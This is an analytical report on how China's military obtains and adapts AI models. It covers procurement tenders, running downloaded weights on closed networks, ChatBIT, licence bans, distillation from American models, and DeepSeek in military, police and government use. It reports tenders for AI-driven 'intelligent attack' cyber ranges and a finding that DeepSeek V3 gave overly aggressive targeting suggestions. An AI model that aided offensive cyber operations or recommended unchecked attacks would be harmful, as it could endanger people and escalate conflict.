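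Many tenders required completion within three to six months of signing, usually on a small budget. Probasco and colleagues think many of these were trials or prototypes, and that the PLA did not expect every one to succeed. The same researchers argue in a later *Foreign Affairs* article that the PLA is using the technology it already has and counting on small gains to add up, according to The Decoder's summary, *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

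A supplier with three to six months and a few hundred thousand dollars cannot train a frontier model, so it has to adapt its own existing model or one that another developer has published. Short deadlines therefore push the PLA towards downloaded weights. They also keep models from going as far out of date, since even at Zhipu's pace of releases, a unit would be at most a version or two behind when its system arrived.

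Quick delivery does not guarantee quick adoption, and the tenders do not show whether anyone built a working system or whether the unit kept using it. Some suppliers would also need data that neither they nor the PLA have. The *Foreign Affairs* article mentions classified images of military equipment and the electronic signatures of radars and weapons, many of which the PLA lacks. Such data is necessary for a system that recognizes an American radar, though not for a language model that summarizes news reports.

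Many tenders accept bids only from companies that have operated for at least three years. DeepSeek and Moonshot both started in 2023, so neither could have qualified during the study period. Probasco and colleagues point out that not every tender includes this rule, citing the PLA's requests for DeepSeek's models as evidence. Those requests don't quite prove the point, since an older software firm could have met the rule and installed DeepSeek's published model.

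### Are the frontier developers among the winners?

McFaul and colleagues do not mention any of the seven frontier developers, or the cloud businesses of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, among the suppliers they discuss. None of the seven can have won as many contracts as iFlytek Digital, the only nontraditional vendor to reach 20. Alibaba and DeepSeek are both based in Zhejiang province, but only five of the 331 suppliers that CSET could locate have their headquarters there. A developer could still have won a few contracts without being mentioned. If it won only one, it would be among the 1,222 winners that nobody classified.

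If a complete search of the award notices found none of the seven firms, that would be fairly good evidence that they were not competing openly for the PLA's advertised AI work in 2023 and 2024. Their absence would not be surprising, because foreign shareholders complicate military licensing for most of them, and contracts averaging $170,048 give Alibaba or Tencent little reason to risk American sanctions.

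The PLA could be using AI developers' models even if the developers' names did not appear in its contract notices. When an integrator wins a contract to install Alibaba's Qwen, the notice gives the integrator's name. It need not identify the model, and it does not show whether the integrator pays Alibaba for technical help. A developer could also sell through a separate company owned by its executives, as iFlytek's case suggests. CSET relied on what firms report about themselves, so it would normally treat such a company as an independent supplier.

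The award data also stop in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, the model that made Chinese open-weight AI famous. Some of the tenders in the 2026 study already mention DeepSeek, but most of the interest in its models came later. CSET's choice of keywords is a smaller problem. Huawei's PanGu is the only Chinese language model on the list, but the list also includes "large model" and "language model", and a notice about Qwen or GLM would probably contain one of those terms.

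The most serious limit of both studies is that they do not cover classified purchases, and CSET does not present either as representative of everything the PLA buys. The public notices can therefore give some evidence about paid support from a developer, but very little about unreleased models, lent staff or military control of research.

Other researchers cannot easily check the tender findings. The documents are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues do not cite individual ones because of their sensitivity, though they invite readers to contact them about sources. In their view, the PLA published such specific requests to reach companies outside the traditional arms industry. That makes the public record most useful for studying small suppliers that the military did not already know. Procurement officers do not need a public tender to find Alibaba or Baidu, and could talk to them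 without publishing a notice.

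## Using published model weights without the developer

A military unit can use an AI model without contacting the developer if its staff can download the published weights and run the model on the unit's own machines. Chinese military researchers have published papers about doing this, so outsiders can follow it in more detail than any deal between the PLA and a developer. However, the papers describe experiments, and units may not have used the results.

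### Running a model on a closed network

Staff use an ordinary internet-connected computer to download the weights from a public hosting site, then check that the file matches the published original. They carry the file into the closed network on a disk, along with the software that runs the model.

The servers need enough AI chip memory to hold all of a model's weights, which normally stay there while it runs. The memory needed is the number of parameters (individual weights) multiplied by the bytes used to store each one, commonly two. Engineers can round the weights to one byte or half a byte each, a step called quantization, but this loses some accuracy.

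| Model | Parameters | At 2 bytes each | At 1 byte | At half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 13B (2023) | 13 billion | 26 GB | 13 GB | 6.5 GB |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB |
| Zhipu GLM-5 (2026) | 744 billion | 1,488 GB | 744 GB | 372 GB |

The small Llama fits on one good graphics card. According to Mondaq, enthusiasts soon had it working on a MacBook with 64 gigabytes of memory, and ran the 65-billion-parameter version on a single Nvidia A100. The weights of that version take up 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, and an A100 has at most 80 gigabytes of memory, so they must have rounded the weights. A server with eight Huawei Ascend 910B chips of 64 gigabytes each has 512 gigabytes, so a unit would need two such servers to run the DeepSeek model at one byte per parameter, or one at half a byte.

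Each conversation also takes up memory. Llama 13B stores about 0.8 megabytes for every token (a word or part of a word) that it has read or written, or 1.7 gigabytes for a conversation at its limit of 2,048 tokens. Twenty analysts with full conversations open at once would use 34 gigabytes, more than the model itself. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design saves computing by using only about 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters for each token, but the rest must stay in memory because the next token may use them.

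A general model is weak on a military's own vocabulary and equipment. Staff can partly fix this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on example questions with good answers. Retraining every weight is expensive, so many engineers use LoRA, which keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A typical table of weights in Llama 13B has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or 26.2 million numbers. LoRA adds the product of two narrow tables, for instance one of 5,120 by 16 and one of 16 by 5,120. These two tables hold 163,840 numbers in total, 0.6% as many, and only these change in training.

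Fine-tuning is a poor way to teach a model facts that change, such as where a ship was last seen, and nobody can cleanly remove a single document from a model that has trained on it. For such material the unit builds a search index. Software cuts the documents into passages and turns each one into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. When an analyst asks a question, the software finds the passages closest in meaning and gives them to the model along with the question. Staff can add and withdraw a report within the same day, and hide passages from analysts who lack the clearance.

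Fine-tuning and retrieval can both make a large difference. A Chinese paper, *A Method for Named Entity Recognition in Military Intelligence Domain*, tested a system that picks out places, organisations, weapons and dates from military texts. With both fine-tuning and retrieval from an index, the system scored 83.2 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of its finds that were correct with the share of all the names that it found. The score fell to 73.5 without fine-tuning and to 68.5 without retrieval. Even the complete system missed about a third of the weapons and equipment, so an analyst could use it to speed up reading but could not rely on it to catch everything.

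Before anyone relies on the model, the staff need to test it on questions outside its training data and compare it with the unmodified original and the analysts' existing tools. A closed network makes this harder because the unit cannot show a puzzling failure to the developer or use a stronger online model to grade the answers.

### What the developer learns and earns

The developer usually earns nothing from published weights and learns nothing about their use, because it does not see what users ask a model that runs on their own machines. Meta, the American owner of Facebook, presents this privacy as an advantage of its Llama models. Users can deploy Llama without passing sensitive data through third parties, according to *Meta expands Llama AI access to key US allies for defense* (2025). A PLA unit that runs a downloaded model on its own machines can likewise keep its data from the developer.

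The download is the developer's best chance to find out who has the model. The official page for Llama 2 asks users to share contact information with Meta, but anyone who copies the file from another user avoids the page. Meta had even less control over the first version, LLaMA. On 24 February 2023 it offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later somebody posted the whole package on the forum 4chan. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, users quickly put copies on the hosting sites GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests.

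A Chinese developer can therefore truthfully say it has no military customers while a military unit uses its model every day. The developer may profit later if engineers who know the free model recommend its paid services, but that would be a separate deal. The unit has no developer support when the system breaks, and it must repeat much of the work whenever it moves to a newer model.

### ChatBIT

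The best-known case of PLA researchers adapting a downloaded model is ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence built on LLaMA. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) described it in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, published in a NUDT journal. Three of the six authors, including the first, Zhang Huaping, worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons of National Defence, and the "BIT" in the name probably refers to it. One author was at Minzu University of China. The other two, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, belonged to institutes of the Academy of Military Sciences. Beijing's municipal science foundation provided the grant. Judging by the listed affiliations and funding, this was a university project with military partners, though the PLA may have given other support that the paper does not list.

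The researchers wanted a model that could work with open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public material such as news and journals. They thought existing models invented too many facts to use directly. They collected about 100,000 dialogue records online, fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on them to make ChatBIT, and compared it with Vicuna-13B, another chatbot built on the same model. ChatBIT scored higher on all four of their measures, by 2.4 points on BLEU and by 1.6 to 3.2 points on three versions of ROUGE.

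BLEU and ROUGE count how many words and phrases in an answer match a reference answer, so they are a weak test of whether a model has stopped inventing facts. A reply that names the wrong city in an otherwise perfect sentence would score almost full marks. Sunny Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, gives two examples from the paper that are easier to judge. Asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT correctly described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna got it wrong. ChatBIT also gave a fuller explanation of a Chinese method for rating weapons. The examples suggest that the training data helped, but the paper's authors chose them.

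ChatBIT became widely known on 1 November 2024, when Reuters published Pomfret and Pang's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. The article said that ChatBIT outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4, which made it sound close to the frontier. The figure seems to come from a more modest claim in *Vicuna* (2023), where LMSYS put its own chatbot at 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, with GPT-4 as the judge, and called the comparison "fun and non-scientific". Vicuna, the academic chatbot that ChatBIT had beaten on military questions, cost about $300 to train.

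Reports also differed on the base model. An early version of the Reuters story, printed in the Taipei Times (2024), identified it as Llama 2, and Cheung also links ChatBIT to Llama 2. The paper's Chinese abstract lists LLaMA-13B, the name of the original model that leaked in 2023, and Reuters later dropped the "2". ChatBIT's base model was therefore about 16 months old when the paper came out in June 2024. It is not known how the authors obtained the model file.

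Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is a little unfair, since those trillions are used in the first stage of training, which Meta had already completed. Vicuna's makers used only about 70,000 conversations for the second stage. But a second stage this small mainly teaches a model vocabulary and a way of answering, and cannot make it much stronger.

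Nobody has shown that a PLA unit used ChatBIT. Reuters could not confirm its abilities or its computing power, the paper did not say whether it had entered service, and Fortune (2024) found it unclear whether anyone was using it. The comparison covered only Vicuna, though stronger models, including Chinese ones, were free to download by the time the paper appeared. The paper listed strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions as uses to explore in future, which suggests that ChatBIT did none of these yet. Cheung told Reuters that the work was the first substantial evidence of PLA experts systematically trying to use open models for military purposes, which still seems fair as a statement about their interest.

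Researchers in the arms industry have also used Llama. Cheung describes a study from Aviation Industry Corporation of China in which Llama 2 chose settings for jamming an enemy's radar while a second, faster program adjusted to the enemy's moves. This raised the jamming program's reward score in simulation by about 25 to 31%. Researchers at an institute under Norinco used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to study how language models could make decisions for simulated troops in training exercises. Both projects are closer to combat use than a chatbot is, but both took place in simulations.

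Zoe Haver's *Artificial Eyes* (June 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, judged it very likely that the PLA and the defence industry had used foreign as well as Chinese models to develop intelligence tools.

### Licences that forbid military use

Meta told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". This was correct for both versions of the model. The *LLaMA License Agreement* from 2023 allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited use for "military purposes" and surveillance. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits use for the military, warfare and espionage.

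Meta had no practical way to enforce this ban. The first licence ends automatically when a user breaks it, but the file stays on the user's disk and works as before. Meta could sue, and the agreement names the courts of San Mateo County, California, but a judge there has no power over a laboratory in Beijing. Meta would also have to find out about the breach, and it might never have heard of ChatBIT if the researchers had not published their work. Cheung calls such terms "paper tigers", and RSIS (2025), a Singapore research school, also says they are hard to enforce once the weights are public. A ban can still deter a company with American customers or assets, such as a Chinese integrator that wants to sell abroad, but the Academy of Military Sciences has no such business to lose.

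Meta added that the role of one "outdated" American model was irrelevant when China was already spending more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI. The company had an interest in playing the case down, and members of Congress who favoured tighter controls were already citing the incident. But Meta's argument still holds. The PLA can now download Chinese models far stronger than the first LLaMA, so even a perfectly enforced American ban would deny it little.

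Three days after the Reuters story, Nick Clegg (2024) announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that US government agencies and contractors could use Meta's Llama for national security. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) put the number at more than a dozen, including Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton. Lockheed Martin (2024) built Llama into a tool that processes large amounts of data on its own premises, much as a PLA unit would. Meta soon extended access to Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In September 2025, according to Meta's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025), it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* kept the general ban on military use, so only the governments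 and contractors that Meta has approved are exempt. The timing of the first announcement may be a coincidence, since arranging a deal with that many agencies and contractors takes longer than three days.

DeepSeek imposes no such ban on R1. It published the model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. The licence therefore allows a military unit to install R1 and an integrator to sell the PLA a system built on it. DeepSeek can set stricter terms for later models, but it cannot withdraw the permission for copies already released. The licence includes no warranty or promise of support. It is also no evidence that DeepSeek wants military users, since thousands of civilian projects use the same licence.

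### Training on the answers of American models

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models closed, so a Chinese laboratory cannot download them. It can still collect the models' answers and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation, in which the stronger model is the teacher and the new one the student. In the classic version, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next word. A customer of a commercial chatbot usually sees only the finished text, so the student learns from that. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's words more likely by lowering the sum of −log *p* over the words of each answer, where *p* is the probability the student gave to each word. If the answers include the teacher's reasoning, the student can learn some of that too.

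On 31 July 2026, Eduardo Baptista reported on a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*. Reuters concluded that researchers linked to the PLA use distillation widely. Cheung had analysed over 60 of the papers for the Jamestown Foundation, and Reuters checked the literature and added about two dozen more cases. NDTV also ran the full story as *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*.

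The story describes two cases involving American models. In a 2025 paper, researchers from Unit 96941, a PLA intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, wrote that outside models were unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could do the same work inside military networks. Reuters describes the code as sensitive. If so, the unit sent sensitive code to an American company, but it may instead have sent harmless code and kept the secret code for the finished model. In the second case, researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write artificial examples for training a program that sorts social media posts for monitoring and censorship.

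Cheung says that military scientists are systematically capturing the reasoning of Western models for surveillance, cyber warfare and tactical decisions. Neither of these cases is a good example, because code summaries and sample posts contain little reasoning, and both teachers were cheap models, well behind the frontier by 2025. The other papers may contain stronger evidence, but Reuters does not say how many of the 80 documents involve an American model. Two of its most military examples apparently do not involve one. In 2024, NUDT shrank an image-processing model so that a drone could navigate and pick out targets after losing contact with its operators. The Academy of Military Sciences fitted a target-recognition model onto field hardware for simulated naval operations. Reuters does not say that either used an American teacher, and engineers often distil their own large models into small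 ones.

The review also cannot show whether any of these systems entered service, since researchers publish many ideas that nobody adopts and armies keep their working systems secret. It does not show how much the American answers contributed either, because a student model starts with most of its abilities and outsiders cannot separate those from what the teacher model added. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the AI data company Sapien, told Reuters that distillation transfers selected capabilities and does not make anyone independent of frontier AI.

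How the researchers reached the American models is also unclear. Anthropic told Reuters that it does not offer commercial access in China or to firms that Beijing controls, and that it monitors for violations. OpenAI did not respond. Both companies can log requests and close accounts, which Meta cannot do with Llama. But a request to summarize code looks the same from a military unit as from any programmer, especially if it comes through a foreign account.

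Chinese military researchers worry about the same technique. In January 2026 a team at the Army Engineering University published a paper on "data-free distillation", which reconstructs a model's abilities without access to its weights, and proposed ways to hide the information that a model's answers reveal. Such defences cannot protect a model whose weights are already public.

Distilling an American model makes less sense for the PLA now than it did in 2023, because the PLA can download Kimi or GLM with all its abilities and run it on a closed network immediately. Shrinking large models will remain useful whichever country they come from, however, because a drone or a field radio cannot carry hundreds of gigabytes of weights. The PLA may also gain American abilities through the Chinese models. In July 2026 the Trump administration alleged that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distillation.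 Moonshot denied it and credited its own innovations.

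## DeepSeek and Qwen in the armed forces, the police and government offices

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and by March a military unit in Anhui province was asking suppliers to connect DeepSeek's models to a system for practising cyberattacks. Over the next 16 months other units asked for DeepSeek too, and some also named Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi or MiniMax's models. There is much more public evidence of what units and researchers wanted than of what they used.

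Papers and patents are the weakest evidence that the military uses a model, because they may describe ideas that nobody adopted. Tenders and contract awards show that a real buyer exists, but not that a system is working. To confirm use, outsiders would need evidence from users or from somebody who has seen the system at work.

### Papers and patents

Chinese military researchers were naming Qwen in patent applications before DeepSeek became famous. Haver describes two applications that institutes of the Academy of Military Sciences filed in late 2024, both for software that condenses public material for intelligence staff. The first-named inventor on one, Geng Guotong, also co-wrote the ChatBIT paper. Both applications list a Qwen model alongside Zhipu's ChatGLM and Meta's Llama. Such lists are weak evidence of use, because applicants have good reason to name every model that might fit,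 to stop rivals avoiding the patent by switching models.

Researchers at a Norinco institute went into more detail in a patent obtained in May 2025. They proposed fine-tuning a ChatGLM-based model on spies' reports, intercepted signals, satellite images and technical data as well as public sources. Military specialists would check the training examples, and a search index would hold the latest intelligence. This is the standard way to adapt an open-weight model, but the secret training material stands out. There is no sign that anyone built the system.

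Reuters' *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* (October 2025) drew on hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records. Two dozen of the tenders and patents were for drones that recognize and track targets or fly in formation with little human help. Beihang University, one of the Seven Sons of National Defence, filed a patent for using DeepSeek to improve how drone swarms make decisions when targeting "low, slow, small" objects, meaning other drones and light aircraft. Reuters could not establish whether all the products existed, and noted that a patent need not describe working technology.

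In May 2025, researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that a system using DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. At 208 scenarios a second, the model could give only a very short answer on each unless it ran on a large cluster, so conventional simulation software may have done most of the calculation. The human planners would have about 17 seconds per scenario. No staff would plan an operation that way, so the 3,600-fold gain does not measure how much faster a real headquarters would work.

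### What military units have asked for

Cheung and Lau (2025) published an early count of tenders for DeepSeek with the Jamestown Foundation, *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. They found dozens of notices from a six-month period that explicitly called for tools built on DeepSeek's models. Cheung had analysed several hundred tenders from the PLA's procurement website. The site carries around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months, so these requests are a tiny share of the total. That share is a poor measure of how much the models matter, because an army also buys food, fuel and building repairs. A bigger weakness of the count is that Cheung and Lau give no exact number and do not explain how they searched.

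Reuters saw the Jamestown study before publication but could not verify all of its tenders. In its own review, Reuters found a dozen tenders from PLA bodies in 2025 that involved DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Qwen. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar, Crawford Lead Letter Asking Pentagon to List DeepSeek* (2025) repeats the highest count, a State Department official's claim that DeepSeek appeared in more than 150 procurement records for the PLA "and other entities". Nobody can compare that figure with the other two without knowing how many of those records were for military buyers. The official also took the records as a sign that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support, but a unit can request a free model without telling its developer.

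Descriptions of individual notices are more useful than the totals. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), quote several notices from CSET's ongoing collection. Two House committees added more in their joint report of 20 November 2026, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarizes.

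| Date | Models named | What the unit wanted | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | DeepSeek "and other large models" | A training system for cyber operations, in Anhui | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, question answering, document writing, flight-path analysis and image comparison | McFaul and Bresnick |
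| January 2026 | Qwen, DeepSeek | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | IANS |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Models on an isolated network, for writing software and building AI agents | IANS |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | IANS |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A training system for cyber operations | IANS |

McFaul and Bresnick also describe a request for a DeepSeek system to control a group of unmanned vehicles, and another for a model to use with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems. The House committees traced the military's interest in commercial models to an October 2024 notice for Zhipu's GLM.

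The command system in the January 2026 notice was probably still unfinished, because the unit was buying servers to support development work with the two models. The project in the May notice was at an even earlier stage. The unit was asking for comments on a plan to run four model families entirely on an internal network with no internet connection. Naming four families suggests that the unit treated the models as interchangeable and did not want to depend on any one developer.

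The DeepSeek-70B named in the May 2025 request is probably the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek published alongside R1 and made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. If so, a PLA laboratory was asking for export-controlled American chips to run a model that was itself partly American. The laboratory also asked for far more hardware than it needed just to run the models. At two bytes per parameter, the two models take up about 204 gigabytes, while sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The remaining capacity would be useful for fine-tuning or other work.

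A cyber range is a closed network where staff can practise attacks and defences without harming real systems. The July 2026 notice specified a model that would support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", and the Anhui notice of March 2025 contains the same two phrases. The same unit may have advertised again, or another unit may have copied the wording from a supplier's brochure. If it was the same project, the unit was still looking for a system 16 months later.

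The request was realistic, because others have already used DeepSeek to attack networks. The security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organizations in 14 countries. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker breached several large South Korean banks that autumn with a Chinese tool running on a DeepSeek model. No one has shown that the PLA was involved in either case.

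Newer models may be less helpful. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (November 2026), report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models, after the commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Alibaba also released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, so a unit could not download it. A unit with older weights on its own network would keep those models' abilities, and it could try to restore the missing skills in a newer open model by fine-tuning.

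Some American politicians claim more than the notices show. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, described DeepSeek in the committee's *NVIDIA Products Used by DeepSeek, People's Liberation Army* as "now integrated" into PLA systems. The committee's later report did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA "is deploying" commercial models, but say their documents do not support comprehensive claims about adoption.

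### Who won the work

Private companies won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek tools for the PLA, according to Cheung and Lau. They think private firms may react faster to a changing market than state-owned enterprises. This fits the CSET award data, in which nontraditional vendors won many small contracts.

Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a computer maker in Shanxi province, won one of the biggest contracts. It has clearance for classified projects and is the only wholly private company in a state programme to replace foreign computer products with Chinese ones. Its servers mostly use Huawei processors and AI chips, and its customers include the PLA and China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, a state-owned maker of rockets and satellites. Cheung and Lau put its defence contracts at tens of millions of renminbi (several million dollars) and say they were all for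 AI hardware. The PLA was therefore paying 100 Trust for machines that could run DeepSeek, but no published evidence shows that DeepSeek received any of the money.

In February 2026 the Cyberspace Force's procurement department banned 100 Trust from all military purchasing for a year for submitting falsified documents in a bid. Charles Sun reports the ban in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), an article for The Diplomat that is copied on QOSHE. Sun describes 100 Trust as a company of 266 people that said Xi Jinping had reviewed its products three times. Nobody has reported which bid contained the falsified documents, so the ban does not prove that the company's DeepSeek systems failed, but it is a good reason not to treat a contract as evidence of a working system.

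Sun argues that because every bidder can now download the same free model, contracts go to the supplier that can adapt it and deliver a working system fastest. He also thinks the purges of senior officers help private firms, because state companies lose the contacts they relied on. Liao and Arostegui, as described earlier, expect the purges to make officers more cautious. Both effects are possible, and officers are probably less afraid to approve a small order for DeepSeek servers than a new missile.

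### Signs of actual use

The firmest public statement from a user came in May 2025. A senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, part of Aviation Industry Corporation of China, told Chinese state media that his team was using DeepSeek and that it could bring new methods to aeronautical research. He had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters. His statement confirms that DeepSeek is used in the arms industry, but for research rather than in aircraft or command posts. He also had reason to praise a national success in public.

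The most visible example is the P60, a military vehicle that Norinco unveiled in February 2025 and that can carry out support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. Party officials promoted it as powered by DeepSeek, but Norinco and DeepSeek did not reply when Reuters asked them about military uses of AI. Norinco had only weeks to add DeepSeek's R1 model, or about two months if it used the earlier V3. A language model is also poorly suited to steering at speed, which depends on cameras, sensors and fast control software. DeepSeek could more plausibly interpret an order or help plan the route.

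Haver found a Chinese defence contractor that said it had supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model for open-source intelligence. On this basis, she judged that the PLA was likely using DeepSeek for intelligence work and had very likely adopted DeepSeek's models quickly in early 2025. She was right to hedge, because the contractor was advertising its own product and, as she warns, such companies tend to exaggerate. Landship Information Technology, which fits AI systems to Norinco and other vehicles, made a similar claim in a white paper written to sell its services. The paper described software on Huawei chips that picks out targets in satellite images and coordinates with radars and aircraft to carry out an operation.

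The robot-dog project is even less certain. In November 2024 the PLA invited bids for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout in groups and clear explosives. Reuters could not tell whether anyone had fulfilled the tender. The tender came two months before DeepSeek released R1, so it is not evidence that the military uses DeepSeek, although news reports often describe the two together. The Chinese military has used armed Unitree robot dogs in drills, according to images in state media.

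### The argument inside the PLA

Chinese military researchers disagree more about how far to trust DeepSeek than about whether to use it. Supporters praise its efficiency. According to a paper from the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), DeepSeek's design uses about 40% less energy in training than models of GPT-4's class, with the same accuracy. According to another paper, DeepSeek is one-eighth the size of GPT-4, small enough for a drone. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size or energy use, so both comparisons rest on outside estimates. The second is also misleading because DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models are far too large for a drone. A drone could carry one of the much smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, but those are weaker.

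Researchers at NUDT's electronic-warfare college see DeepSeek as a way to combine radar, satellite and drone data into one picture of the electromagnetic environment, so that commanders can change tactics sooner. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models work with text, so other software would first have to turn the signals into words and numbers. The language model would then have a narrower but useful job, such as explaining the sensor findings to a commander.

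Experts at the Chengdu Aircraft Design Research Institute, another part of the state aircraft maker, have also written in favour of DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau think such support influences PLA decisions because it lets advocates claim both technical rigour and practical relevance.

Researchers at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy consider DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous weapons. They consider V3 more compact, but found its reasoning shallower and some of its tactical suggestions unstable or dangerous, including overly aggressive choices of targets. V3 and R1 have the same number of parameters, so the claimed difference in size must be a mistake or refer to a smaller version. The complaint about targets matters more, because a model that recommends too many attacks could start an escalation, and a tired officer might approve its list without checking each entry.

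Other evaluations found that response times varied, results were hard to reproduce when the network was under strain, and the tests were too small to support firm conclusions. Some analysts also worry about using a public model at all, because an enemy can download the same weights and look for inputs that mislead the model. Supporters suggest federated verification, watermarks that make outputs traceable, and stronger login checks. These measures could help against theft and tampering, but would do little about bad recommendations from a model that has not been tampered with.

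The military part of Cheung and Lau's account of this debate rests on only five Chinese papers and a press report. Two of the papers contain both praise and reservations, so the advocates and sceptics are partly the same people. Neither Cheung and Lau nor Reuters found an order from the high command that settles the question, so individual units seem to be making their own choices.

PLA researchers had many of these doubts before DeepSeek appeared. In February 2024 researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences wrote that systems like ChatGPT could greatly improve the intelligence available to commanders, but that their limits could have catastrophic consequences. An article in the PLA's newspaper that August said that a model is limited to its training data and needs fresh intelligence to judge a battlefield. Giving the model a searchable index of recent reports partly solves this problem,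 but only if the reports are correct. An earlier paper from the Academy reported a shortage of training material, partly because state secrets are hard to use.

DeepSeek removed one political objection. In June 2024, researchers at China's main police university had warned that ChatGPT could bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work, a worry that a Chinese model avoids. Cheung and Lau describe a wider enthusiasm for "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning control over one's own AI. But Chinese developers must train their models to follow the Party's line, and Haver warns that such models could make intelligence less objective. For example, an officer who asks how Taiwanese voters would react to a blockade needs an accurate answer, even if the Party would not like it.

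### Police and surveillance

Chinese police forces are trying DeepSeek mainly to combine case data, write incident reports, advise officers on the street and support surveillance. For surveillance, police researchers describe systems that analyse faces, vehicles and crowds on video in real time and try to predict trouble. Chinese police had face recognition long before DeepSeek, so the language model probably adds a way to search and summarize what the cameras have already identified.

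Most of this is still at the pilot stage, according to Cheung and Lau. They add that local police rely heavily on manpower and use DeepSeek mostly for drafting documents. That is plausible, but they cite Minxin Pei's book *The Sentinel State*, which came out in 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, so it can support the point about manpower but not the one about DeepSeek.

The articles that make the biggest claims come from people with reasons to be enthusiastic. One, in a security industry magazine, praises DeepSeek for finding emerging trouble spots by combining traffic, online behaviour and population data. Another, in the journal of a police college in Guangzhou, presents it as a tool for "stability maintenance", the Party's term for preventing unrest. Chinese police writers acknowledge problems with data security, biased algorithms and transparency, but none of this literature measures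 whether the systems prevent crime.

Police use is relevant to the PLA because both forces want to search large collections of video, translate intercepted messages and monitor social media. However, they have separate chains of command, and a police contract is not evidence of a military one. Some of the 150 records the State Department counted may be police purchases, which is another reason to treat that number carefully.

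### Government offices and hospitals

Local governments rushed to install DeepSeek in the weeks after R1 appeared. In February 2025 the Futian district of Shenzhen announced 70 "AI employees" built on DeepSeek, which checked official documents and sorted residents' requests, among other tasks. Hospitals installed the models on their own servers to draft medical records and help doctors interpret results. Because the weights were free to download, hospitals could do this quickly and keep patients' data on site.

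The central government encouraged the use of AI but soon tried to regulate it. In October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, issued guidelines for large models in government work. County governments were in principle to reuse computing and models from higher levels instead of building their own. Officials were not to enter state secrets into models that weren't cleared to handle them, and offices had to guard against hallucination, the tendency of models to state false things with confidence. The guidelines cover civilian government and do not bind the PLA, but the same concerns about waste, leaks and false information apply to military units.

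The July 2026 medical notice shows how similar civilian and military needs can be. The PLA runs its own hospitals, and the unit wanted a locally run DeepSeek or Qwen model to help write records, check their quality and support clinical decisions. A supplier that had installed the same kind of system in a city hospital could have bid with few changes to it.

### Why civilian adoption helps the military

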